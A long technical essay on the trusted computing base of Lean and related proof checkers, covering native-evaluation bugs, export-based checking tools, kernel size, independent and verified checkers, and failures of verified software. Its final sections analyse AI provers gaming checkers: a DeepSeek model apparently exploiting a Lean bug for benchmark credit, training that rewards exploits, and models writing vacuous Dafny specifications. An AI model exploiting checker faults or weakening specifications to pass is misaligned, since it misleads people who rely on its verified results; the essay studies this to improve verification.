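
Like Rocq, Lean offers a faster way to do long calculations than its kernel's step-by-step method. Lean's version, native evaluation, compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it. The kernel then accepts the result as an axiom without checking the calculation.

That makes the compiler part of the TCB, along with much else. Library authors can attach a faster replacement to a Lean function, and the compiled program runs the replacement instead of the definition that the kernel uses. The kernel doesn't check that the two agree. If they don't, native evaluation can produce an invalid proof, according to the manual.

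Trail of Bits found a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code of a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of any real string, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the extracted part was empty, while native evaluation "proved" that it contained text. This contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

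The fault was in the compiled string function. The kernel correctly checked an inference from a false axiom. The blue check marks appeared as usual, but the problem was visible in the axiom listing, which contained the three standard axioms and a fourth whose name identifies it as a product of native evaluation.

All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault. The function also had a memory-safety problem, for which the developers merged a fix about three hours after the report. They removed the remaining disagreement between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report, and the first release candidate of version 4.34.0 includes that repair.

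The kernel was not at fault, but anyone who accepts native evaluation is in effect using a larger checker, made up of the kernel, the compiler and every replacement function the calculation uses. That checker accepted a proof of something that doesn't follow, so the case belongs with unsound checkers. Rocq's developers already count errors in their fast evaluation engines as critical bugs. The main difference is that Lean records the additional trust as an axiom, so a reader who insisted on the three standard axioms was never exposed to the string bug.

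Lean's developers have made that record more precise. Before version 4.29, every native calculation appeared in the listing as the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Now the usual commands for native evaluation create a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results came from compiled code. According to the manual, specific uses of native evaluation inside well-made proof commands are generally trustworthy, because the additional trusted code is fixed and people have vetted it. The risk is greater when anyone can choose which function to run.

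### Checking the proof outside the program that built it

The axiom listing is limited because it runs inside the Lean session that has just executed the untrusted code. The tool lean4checker avoids some of this problem by reading the files where Lean stores compiled theorems and proofs, and sending their contents through the kernel again. This catches a theorem added to Lean's records without a valid proof. But lean4checker does not check that the files have the correct structure, which a determined attacker could exploit, and it cannot check whether a theorem is the one the user wanted.

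*Exporting* a proof goes further. A separate program, lean4export, reads the compiled files and writes out the definitions, statements and proofs. The export contains the low-level terms but not the commands that produced them, so a checker can read it without running any of the author's code. The format is simple enough that both Lean's own kernel and independent checkers such as nanoda can read it.

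Comparator combines export with a comparison of statements. The user writes a *challenge file*, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The other party supplies a *solution file* with the same theorem and a proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge file and exports the result.
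2. It compiles and exports the solution file separately. Both steps run in a sandbox, which restricts where the running code can write.
3. It checks that the theorem is the same in both exports, together with every definition that the statement depends on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda.

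Henrik Böving, who developed the tool, explained in Rute's thread why the export needs its own process. Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that a program follows without checking them, so a hostile file might take control of the program that opens it. If comparator opened the file, it might print "accepted" regardless of the proof. If only the exporter opens it, the worst the file can do is make the exporter send bad data, which comparator checks like any other data.

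Böving put the core of the checking logic at 176 lines. One recent proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds to check on a single processor core, and most of the time goes to compiling and exporting. That is fast enough for a final verdict but slow for checking proofs in bulk. Axiom's *verify_proof*, the documentation for a faster tool, says that the tool trusts the Lean environment and that a creative adversary can exploit this. It refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation.

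The table shows what each remedy does by itself. In the last column, comparator permits only the three standard axioms.

| Problem | Axiom listing | lean4checker | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof or extra axiom | Shows it | Accepts the axiom | Rejects the proof |
| Result from compiled code | Shows it | Cannot redo the calculation | Rejects the proof |
| False theorem added without the kernel's approval | May show nothing | Usually catches it | Rejects the proof |
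| Redefined name or notation in the solution | Shows nothing | Accepts it | Rejects it, because the statements differ |
| Mistake in the statement that the user wrote | Shows nothing | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Comparator compares statements literally, so it can reject a solution whose statement is equivalent to the challenge but written differently. This is somewhat inconvenient, but users never have to wonder whether a match hides a difference in meaning.

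Comparator also requires the challenge file and everything it imports to be trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because code in the solution could have altered the challenge. The sandbox and the operating system have to work correctly. If the user also turns on nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

SafeVerify, an earlier tool listed on Reservoir, also compares a submission with a separate specification. A marketplace that pays bounties for theorems uses it. Lean's developers now run a public leaderboard for AI provers, where comparator verifies the solutions, according to the Lean announcement.

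The challenge file can still be wrong. Reservoir gives an example in which the solver must supply a proposition X and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when X does. The intended answer for X is "true" or "false", which would settle the question. But a solver can let X be the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this answer because it meets every formal requirement. This is a wrong statement like those in the benchmarks, since the challenge doesn't require X to be "true" or "false". Reservoir therefore tells users to have a person or another program inspect every answer of this type.

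Rute expected challenge files to contain mistakes "a large number of times". He also expected that people would often have to judge proofs that had no challenge written beforehand. He suggested extracting the statement and its definitions from the finished solution, which would reduce thousands of lines to a few that a person could read. Böving thought that generating the challenge automatically from an untrusted source was a trap, because comparator relies on the challenge being correct. Rute's other suggestion avoids this problem when the theorem is easy to state. Somebody writes the statement again without relying on the solution, then uses the original proof to prove the new version. If the original had redefined a symbol, the proof would fail unless the two versions were equivalent.

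## What a small trusted computing base prevents and what it leaves untouched

After Comparator has matched the statements and checked the axioms, the verdict depends mainly on Lean's kernel and, for users who turn it on, nanoda. People usually trust these programs because they are small. That trust has three premises:

- A short program has fewer faults than a long one.
- People can read a short program in full, or prove it correct.
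- Somebody else can write a short program again from scratch, and two separately written programs are unlikely to accept the same bad proof.

The de Bruijn criterion addresses the third premise. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began an early project to check mathematics by computer in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic can then ignore the proof assistant and check the proofs with any program they trust, including one they write themselves.

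All three premises concern whether S follows from the axioms, not whether S means P.

### How much code a user has to trust

Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked other Lean users how many lines of code they have to trust. He had told people for years that Lean has a small core, and they had begun to ask for a number. In deciding what to count, he left out native evaluation but included the code that makes it appear in the axiom listing, because a fault there would hide the extra trust that native evaluation requires. He also left out the editor extension, although a bad enough bug in it could mislead people about what Lean had checked.

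The lecture notes' figure of a couple of thousand lines for Lean's kernel is probably too low. The mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000, though he warned that he was no great authority. He believed that the kernel's developers had not tried to make it as small as possible, and that the boundary between it and the rest of Lean is somewhat blurred. He put the external checkers lean4lean and nanoda at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code for printing formulas. A stripped-down checker might come closer to the lecture notes' figure.

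HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much simpler logic, has a far smaller kernel, which a commenter on Hacker News puts at about 500 lines in a single file. Dafny has a much larger trusted base because its users also have to trust the solver Z3, which alone has hundreds of thousands of lines.

### Whether fewer lines mean fewer faults

Suppose that programmers leave one exploitable fault per 10,000 lines, scattered at random. A program with n lines then has n/10,000 faults on average, and the chance that it has none is e to the power −n/10,000. (The rate is invented, and so is the round figure for the solver.)

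| Trusted program | Lines | Expected faults | Chance of no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel | 500 | 0.05 | 95% |
| A checker such as nanoda | 7,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Lean's kernel | 20,000 | 2 | 14% |
| An SMT solver | 300,000 | 30 | practically zero |

Lean's record in the summer of 2026 was worse than this. Its developers fixed eight soundness faults, six of them in the kernel itself. That is three kernel faults per 10,000 lines if van Doorn's guess at the kernel's size is right. Nanoda had two known faults in about 7,000 lines, nearly the same rate. These counts are too small for the match to mean much, and nobody knows how many faults remain, but they are consistent with the smaller checker having fewer faults because it is smaller.

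Even a tiny kernel can be unsound. One of its basic jobs is substitution, which replaces a variable in a formula with an expression. For example, it is true that for every n there is an m different from n, so the kernel may replace n with any expression. But if it replaces n with an outside variable also named m, the result is "there is an m different from m", which is false. A correct kernel renames one of the variables first. In the mailing-list discussion that Schmalz started, Mark Adams remarks that most, and perhaps all, of the systems in HOL Light's family have had trouble with such operations at some stage.

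Size also determines how much of a program people can read. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need two and a half hours for HOL Light's kernel, 100 hours for Lean's and 1,500 for the solver. But a reader can easily fail to notice that a check is missing. Porting Lean's code for inductive types to lean4lean required reading it closely enough to rewrite it in another language, yet the port also lacked the check whose absence allowed the Collatz "disproof".

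### Paulson's criticism of Lean's kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, criticizes the design of Lean's kernel in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic. He thinks the kernel does jobs that other code could do without having to be trusted. He does not claim that Isabelle is safe, and allows that "a new and monstrous bug" could turn up there the next day.

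Isabelle and HOL Light keep their kernels small with a design that goes back to LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s. A theorem is a value of a protected data type that only the kernel's functions can create, and each function corresponds to one rule of the logic. A user's program may call these functions in any order, and any theorem it produces must have been derived by those rules. The system doesn't have to keep the proof, because the kernel checked every step as it happened.

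Lean and Rocq keep the finished proof as a term, or *proof object*, that a kernel can check later. The object has to stay reasonably small, so the kernel must do a lot of calculation itself. For example, one proof that 7919 is prime tries every possible divisor up to 88. HOL Light breaks each division into elementary inferences and can discard them as it goes. A proof object that recorded all of them would be long, and for harder calculations enormous. Lean can instead record the single claim that a primality-testing function returns "true" for 7919, and its kernel runs the function. But to run it, the kernel has to support recursive functions, the inductive types they work on, and equality by calculation.

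According to a Hacker News discussion, Paulson writes that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". Isabelle and HOL Light build recursive functions outside the kernel from simpler notions and prove that they behave as they should, which Paulson calls "hard toil". A mistake in this work can make the construction fail, but can't produce a false theorem.

The summer's bugs give him considerable support. Five of the eight could not have occurred in a kernel like HOL Light's, because they were in code for features it doesn't have. Two of the five involved nested inductive types, and the other three involved universe levels, the record of earlier equality tests, and the test for whether an expression is a proposition.

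Commenters on Hacker News raise several objections:

- Users of Lean and Rocq want to run the functions they reason about. A function that exists only as an abstract set of input–output pairs is hard to evaluate.
- The LCF design relies on the programming language to protect the theorem type. If the language has a hole in its type system, a program could forge a theorem, so the language's implementation belongs to the TCB as well.
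- Proof objects let other people recheck a result with other software.

Another commenter gives a good answer to the first objection by pointing out that Isabelle can export a program from a definition without any proof object. The commenter would start from a simple logic and add faster methods only after somebody has proved them correct. This used to be too laborious for most projects, but the commenter argues that formalization is now fast enough to make it practical.

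The third objection is much stronger. The checks on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on an exported proof that anyone could check with a program of their choice. With a small kernel that kept no proof, people would have had to rerun 17 million lines of somebody else's code in the original system.

De Moura's post-mortem takes a similar position, although the passages reproduced on Tildes don't mention Paulson or discuss what belongs in the kernel. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users have current versions of both programs. So Paulson's case is mostly about the first premise, that a smaller kernel has fewer faults, while de Moura relies on the third. Both can be right. The July and August changes mostly added checks to the kernel, so it has probably grown.

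One commenter claims that Lean has had more soundness bugs than any other prover. Rocq's developers list 49 fixed bugs, far more than Lean's eight from the summer, so the claim is doubtful unless Lean had dozens of earlier ones. The two lists also count different things.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of containing an exploitable fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both checkers have one is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If the second checker is a port of the first, it may inherit the fault. Let c be the chance that a fault in the original carries over to the port. If it doesn't carry over, the port can still have a fault of its own. The chance that both are faulty is then

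0.01 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.01).

| Chance c that a fault carries over | Chance that both checkers are faulty |
|---|---|
| 0 (separately written) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 920 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 80% | about 1 in 125 |
| 100% (an exact copy) | 1 in 100 |

Even a little copying greatly raises the combined risk, which is already about eleven times that of two independent checkers when c is 10%. When c is 80%, the second checker hardly helps.

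Lean4lean is such a port. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, describes it on the page *Checker "lean4lean"* as derived directly from the official kernel's C++ code and "not really an independent implementation". It shared the Collatz fault because it was derived from that code.

Several kernels are useful because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times notes. But old copies of nanoda, which lacked the kernel's bug, still accepted the Collatz "disproof" because of a different one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that this was possible because the position the kernel left unchecked could hold whatever would make the other checker accept the proof. Two faults can't always be combined this way, so 1 in 10,000 is an upper limit for independent checkers in the example.

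The 1 in 100 is the weakest part of the calculation. At the end of July 2026, the official kernel and week-old copies of nanoda both had exploitable faults, so the relevant chance was 1 for a proof built to exploit them. An honest proof would have to hit a fault by accident. If that happens once in 100,000 times with each checker, and independently, both will wrongly accept the proof once in 10 billion times. A second checker is therefore excellent protection against accidents, but it helps against a deliberate attack only if the attacker can't find a usable fault in it. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 in The Lean Language Reference recommend external checkers because some of the kernel's bugs survived export to a separate process.

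Using a second checker is practical even for very large libraries. On the arena's hardware, nanoda checked all of Mathlib in 16 minutes with four threads, and lean4lean took 40 minutes. Both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the collection. Test names such as `nested-unused-param` suggest that people add past bugs to the collection. A perfect score therefore shows that a checker handles known faults, but it is only weak evidence about unknown ones.

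The checkers did worse on the valid proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda accepted 148 of 150 and couldn't process the other two. Lean4lean rejected seven, including a large file named `navier-stokes-euler`. Wrong rejections can't cause a false verification, but a user who requires every available checker to accept a proof will sometimes reject a valid one.

Another 30 tests have no official right answer. Nanoda ran out of time on two of them, and the two checkers disagreed on two of the remaining 28, both of which involve universe levels. In one set of three tests, named after the transitivity of equality, both checkers accept the two halves of an argument but reject the test that combines them. This looks like the same gap in the kernel's equality test that led to one of the August bugs.

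In January 2026, Joachim Breitner wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that he expected more such corner cases, where nobody is sure whether the official kernel's behaviour is "just an implementation choice" or something every checker must reproduce. This limits how independent a second checker can be, because where no written rule exists, its programmer has to find out what the official kernel does and copy it, which makes the checker a port of that kernel. Two programmers can also misread a written rule in the same way.

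### Checkers with their own proofs

Testing and rewriting reduce the chance of a fault. A verified checker comes with a formal proof that no fault in it would let a false theorem through. The Lean community ran two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, on the Riemann hypothesis.

The theorem about con-leche rules out an inconsistency in Lean's logic, as long as the set theory behind the theorem is sound. Nanoda cannot rule this out, because if the logic were inconsistent, every checker that implemented it correctly would accept a proof of `False`, even if it were written independently. Lean's universes require the usual axioms of set theory plus an unlimited supply of inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Set theorists have studied these for about a century without finding a contradiction. An inconsistency there would be a major mathematical discovery rather than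 a programming bug.

Besides set theory, the guarantee assumes that the theorem about the checker is formalized correctly. That theorem has to define Lean's logic and what counts as a false proof, and somebody has to check those definitions by reading them, although there is far less to read than in a kernel.

Some proof checker also had to accept the proof that this checker is correct. If that was Lean's kernel, a soundness bug in the kernel could in principle have let a wrong proof through. The arena's collection includes an exported proof named `con-leche`, presumably this one, which nanoda and lean4lean both accept. The risk is small in practice, because developers who honestly try to prove their checker correct are very unlikely to hit a soundness bug that happens to hide a mistake in the checker.

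Finally, the theorem is about the checker as a mathematical object, but a computer runs a compiled program, so the compiler, runtime, operating system and processor all stay in the trusted computing base. One of the eight faults in Lean that summer was in a runtime counter, which a proof about the checker's logic would not have covered. Running two verified checkers helps if they use different compilers and runtimes.

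A partial proof protects only the parts it covers. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a project that has proved parts of the lean4lean checker correct. The proof had already exposed one soundness bug, which the project fixed, and Carneiro plans to use it to justify future changes to Lean's kernel. But the verified parts evidently didn't include the code for nested inductive types, because lean4lean still had the Collatz fault there.

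### Where verified programs have failed

A theorem about a program raises the same issues, plus some new ones. In Lean or Rocq, the kernel checks a proof about the program's definition, but the computer runs compiled code that exchanges data with files, networks and libraries. The proof usually covers only part of what runs.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues measured the effect in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems in which several computers coordinate their work. Programmers had verified one with Dafny and the other two with Rocq, then called Coq. The study found 16 bugs:

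| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and the operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols themselves, which is impressive because distributed protocols are easy to get wrong. But even a perfect checker would have prevented at most the two bugs in the tools, leaving the other 14. Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes can't give a general rate, although studies of other verified software found a similar pattern. In 2011, tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, revealed bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimization passes.

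*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of much newer software. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems, slightly simplified, is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
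```

For any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing it and then decompressing the result returns the original. The blog post concludes that decompression is exactly the inverse of compression, which goes a little further than the theorem does. The theorem covers only inputs to `decompress` that `compress` produced. It does not constrain what happens to a corrupt file, or to one that an attacker wrote by hand. On its own it also doesn't require any compression, because two functions that merely copy their input would satisfy it. (The project has other proofs about the compression format.)

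The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code would not learn that it had a proof and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They made almost 106 million test runs on the code that compresses and decompresses data and unpacks several archive formats. The agent also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib.

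Testing found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found two other bugs. One was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved any theorems about. The module read each entry's size from its header and requested that much memory without checking the number, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the actual file.

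The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file header gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves a 23-byte buffer. It then tries to read n bytes into that buffer, which overwrites adjacent memory. All versions of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug. A proposed fix was awaiting approval when the blog post appeared.

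Neither bug made a theorem false. The archive module had no specification, and the theorems about compression assumed that the runtime works. Checking the proofs with nanoda or con-leche would not have caught either bug. Reading the list of theorems would have revealed the gap in the archive module, since none of them mentions it, but not the arithmetic bug in the runtime.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging but limited. The fuzzers and memory-checking tools looked mainly for crashes and illegal memory access, which ordinary Lean code largely rules out even without a theorem. They probably would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing, so the evidence against that kind of error comes from the proof.

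Paulson had made a broader version of the same point in the discussion that Schmalz started. He wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". That is one expert's experience with honest users, and the Collatz "disproof" is at least a partial exception. But it agrees with Fonseca's count and with lean-zip, and it explains why Paulson, who criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much, doesn't think a smaller one would fix most failures.

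The table sets the main kinds of failure against four defences. The second checker is one that somebody wrote separately, like nanoda.

| What goes wrong | Small kernel | Second checker | Verified checker | Reading the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elaborator or a proof command builds a bad proof | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it | No help |
| The kernel has a bug | Makes this less likely | Rejects the bad proof, unless the proof also exploits a bug in the second checker | Rejects the bad proof, if the checker's own assumptions hold | No help |
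| The logic is inconsistent | No help | No help, because it implements the same logic | Rules this out, relative to set theory | No help |
| The compiler or runtime under the checker has a fault | Little help | Helps if it uses a different compiler and runtime | No help, because its proof doesn't cover them | No help |
| The proof uses a false extra axiom | Accepts the proof | Accepts the proof, unless the user restricts the axioms | Rejects the proof or loses its guarantee | Helps only if the reader also looks at the axiom listing |
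| The statement doesn't mean what people intended | No help | No help | No help | Can find it |
| Unverified code around a verified program has a fault | No help | No help | No help | Can show that no theorem covers the code |

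## What changes when a system searches for accepted proofs

A mathematician using a proof assistant wants a true theorem and stops after proving it. An AI prover can make thousands of attempts at the same statement, and the people who run it keep whatever the checker accepts. Errors too rare to matter to the mathematician can therefore make up much of what the search produces.

### Wrong statements among the successes

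The earlier example of 20 accidentally easy statements among 1,000 is one case of a general formula. Suppose that a share m of a collection's formal statements are wrong but easy, and that a prover succeeds on each of these with probability q. The other statements are faithful, and the prover succeeds on each with probability p. Out of N statements it proves about mqN wrong ones and (1 − m)pN faithful ones. The chance that a proved statement is a misformalization is therefore

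mq / (mq + (1 − m)p).

Let m be 0.05 and q be 0.8 (all the inputs are invented). On a benchmark that provers have nearly solved, p might also be 0.8, and the result is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5%. On a list of open problems, p might be 0.01, and the result is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0095), or about 81%.

The same calculation in odds shows where the jump comes from. Before anyone runs the prover, the odds that a statement is wrong and easy are 1 to 19. An accepted proof multiplies those odds by q/p. On the benchmark that factor is 1, so an accepted proof is no evidence about whether the statement is right. On the open problems it is 80, which raises the odds to 80 to 19.

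Reviewing the statements helps, but to bring the 81% down to 5% with the same q and p, reviewers could leave only about one statement in 1,500 that is both wrong and easy to prove. Formal Conjectures, the repository of open problems in Lean, has accepted about one correction for every seven statements, though many of the corrected errors probably made the statement too hard rather than too easy.

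Statements that are too strong are false, so a sound checker accepts no proof of them and they don't enter the formula. They appear among the failures instead. Liu and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write thousands of Lean statements of small facts, asked experts to try 138 that the AI provers had not solved. The experts proved 107, and most of the other 31 lacked a hypothesis. The audit shows that most of the unsolved statements are true, but it can't show how many of the 1,506 proved ones are too weak, because it sampled none of them.

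More searching doesn't necessarily make the share of wrong results worse. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of proving a wrong and easy statement and a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a faithful one, with m still at 0.05 and every attempt independent:

| Attempts per statement | Faithful statements proved | Share of accepted proofs that prove the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 98% |
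| 100 | 1% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8% |

A prover working through a list of hard problems runs out of easy wrong statements early, and after that it proves only faithful ones. The first few successes therefore deserve the most suspicion. But if the prover has no chance of proving the faithful statements, the wrong ones remain its only successes however long it runs.

### A million attempts at one checker

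With a faulty checker, more searching raises the chance of accepting a bad proof. Suppose that one attempt in a million triggers a fault that makes the checker accept a bad proof. Somebody who checks 1,000 proofs in a career has a 0.1% chance of meeting the fault. A system that makes a million independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance, since the chance that every attempt misses the fault is 0.999999 to the power 1,000,000, or about 37%.

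A million attempts is not many for an AI prover. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training stage in which each round used 256 problems and 32 candidate proofs for each, or 8,192 attempts, so 122 rounds make about a million. The prover got its best score on the miniF2F test problems with up to 8,192 attempts at each of 244 problems, about two million in all. With the same invented fault, two million attempts would raise the chance to 86%.

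The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and real attempts aren't independent, because one model's proofs resemble one another. If the model never writes the unusual definition that triggers the fault, even a billion attempts won't trigger it, but if its usual style is close to that definition, a few thousand may be enough.

Training also changes how often exploits appear, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In the training that Ren and colleagues describe, a proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the method compares each reward with the average for the 32 candidate proofs of the same theorem. A proof that is the only success among the 32 scores 0.97 above that average, whereas if all 32 succeed, each scores exactly the average. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on theorems the model can't prove legitimately.

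The DeepSeek team trained only on challenging problems that an earlier version of the model could solve. That filter probably kept some flawed statements, since a statement that the model occasionally proves because of a flaw in the statement looks like a suitably hard problem.

### Which fault is worth more in training

Measured by the number of available rewards, a kernel bug can be a much better target for a prover than weak theorem statements. If a training set has 10,000 theorems and 500 of them have weak statements, a prover that can exploit a kernel bug could collect a reward on all 10,000, including any that are false, while a prover that exploits only the weak statements could collect at most 500 rewards.

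A bug in the proof checker is also harder for a system to find than a wrong theorem statement, and harder to keep exploiting. A success rate near 100% would alert the people running the training, who can also test for exploits by mixing in a few theorems they know to be false. Once Lean's developers fix the bug, rechecking the stored proofs removes the ones that relied on it. The model may keep writing the exploit, but it no longer gets rewarded for it.

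Looking for flaws in theorem statements is a more general method than exploiting a particular flaw, which helps only where that flaw occurs. A prover might learn to begin every problem by testing whether the hypotheses contradict one another, or by setting every variable to zero. These checks take little compute and would work on any carelessly written collection of statements, so the habit could carry over from training exercises to open problems and program specifications. Trainers can't simply penalize this habit, because many good proofs start by checking extreme cases or ruling out an impossible one.

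How far such a habit transfers has not been measured, so any estimate is a guess. DeepSeek's prover used the false hypothesis in the fourth-root problem, which Kimina-Prover missed, but one example doesn't show that training taught DeepSeek's prover to look for false hypotheses.

### A shortcut that passed for a skill

Ren and colleagues report that the larger of the two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 23 when it wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, including 13 that the larger model had not solved. The larger model solved 16 in the same mode.

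Ren and colleagues present the 13 extra solutions as an unexpected finding about skills that a model discovers through reinforcement learning. They noticed that the small model often used two library functions that the large model's proofs didn't use. Both functions concern cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. They suggest that using these functions helped with problems that need careful handling of cardinalities.

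Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce two of the small model's PutnamBench proofs, and both contain cardinal numbers together with the faulty `apply?` command. One of the problems concerns an n × n table whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. If the table contains an a × b block of ones, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. Stripped of its preliminaries, the proof runs as follows:

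1. Converting ab to a cardinal number and back gives ab.
2. The result is at most what the same conversion gives for n.
3. Converting n to a cardinal number and back gives n.

The second step is the whole problem, and its proof is `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a fact that would complete it. The command found none and left a hidden gap. The bug also requires a second error, and the detour through cardinal numbers caused one about universe levels. The DeepSeek team ran its experiments on Lean 4.9.0, which still had the bug.

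At least in these two proofs, the cardinal numbers were useful because they triggered the bug. The other 11 extra solutions may be genuine, but Ren and colleagues found the same pattern "frequently" in the small model's output, so it would be surprising if all 11 were.

The published score also seems to have changed. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper about a later prover, reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49 with the same number of attempts. The reason for the lower figure is unclear. Two withdrawn proofs would explain it, but the two faulty proofs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print came from the small model, and the large model scored the 49.

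The pattern most likely comes from training. The small model learned first from the large model's proofs and then through reinforcement learning. If training used the same version of Lean, a proof with a hidden gap received the full reward. Accepted proofs were also added to the training data for the mode without written reasoning, so the model would have been trained to imitate any false ones. The large model's proofs don't use cardinal numbers, which fits this account. Counting how often the pattern appears in the small model's output before and after reinforcement learning would be a much better test.

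Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three known proofs from one family of models are too little evidence for a claim about every loophole, but they do support the paper's advice to make the check used for rewards during training as strict as possible.

### Who writes the statement

If a person fixes the formal statement in advance, and a tool such as Comparator confirms that the prover hasn't changed it, the prover can exploit only faults in the checker or flaws already in the statement. Such flaws occur even in purpose-built benchmarks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether models can write a program and a correctness proof for a given specification. It reports the tasks from one source separately because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

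Benchmark authors usually state a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a prover could then cite this unproved theorem as its own proof. They recommend the command `proof_wanted` instead, which makes Lean check that the statement is well formed but doesn't let later proofs use it.

A model that writes the statement as well has a much easier route. As *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) puts the problem, a verified program then certifies whatever the model chose to state. Suppose that the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the model writes this in Dafny:

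```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the *postcondition*, a claim about the result that Dafny must prove. Dafny proves it because 0 is at least 0. The method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

Rewarding a model for acceptance alone gives it an incentive to write weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a correct program with a correct specification can still fail to verify if the model doesn't supply strong enough intermediate claims for the solver. A weaker specification needs fewer of these claims, so it passes more often on average.

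This can happen even if nobody rewards weakness directly. Suppose a system keeps writing new formalizations of one hard problem until it can prove one. With the earlier numbers, each formalization has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of being wrong and leading to an accepted proof. Over 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one such proof is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If the system has almost no chance of proving a faithful version, it will probably end up proving a wrong one, even though each of its formalizations is no more likely to be wrong than anyone else's.

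Repairing statements automatically can have a similar effect. In work by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 first judged whether a proposed statement was true, and a model then edited the Lean text until it compiled. They acknowledge that compiling shows only that the repaired statement is well formed, not that it keeps its original meaning. As a partial safeguard against empty results, they removed 289 statements that a standard automatic command could prove immediately.

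### Verified programs with almost nothing to verify

The gap between acceptance and meaning can be very wide in model-written code. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming tasks and looked at what the accepted programs had claimed:

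| Tasks | Programs that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About 95% of the "verified" programs on HumanEval had no specification of their results for Dafny to prove. Dafny had still checked other properties, such as termination. The files included examples of correct output, but Dafny assumes these during verification and tests them only when the program runs.

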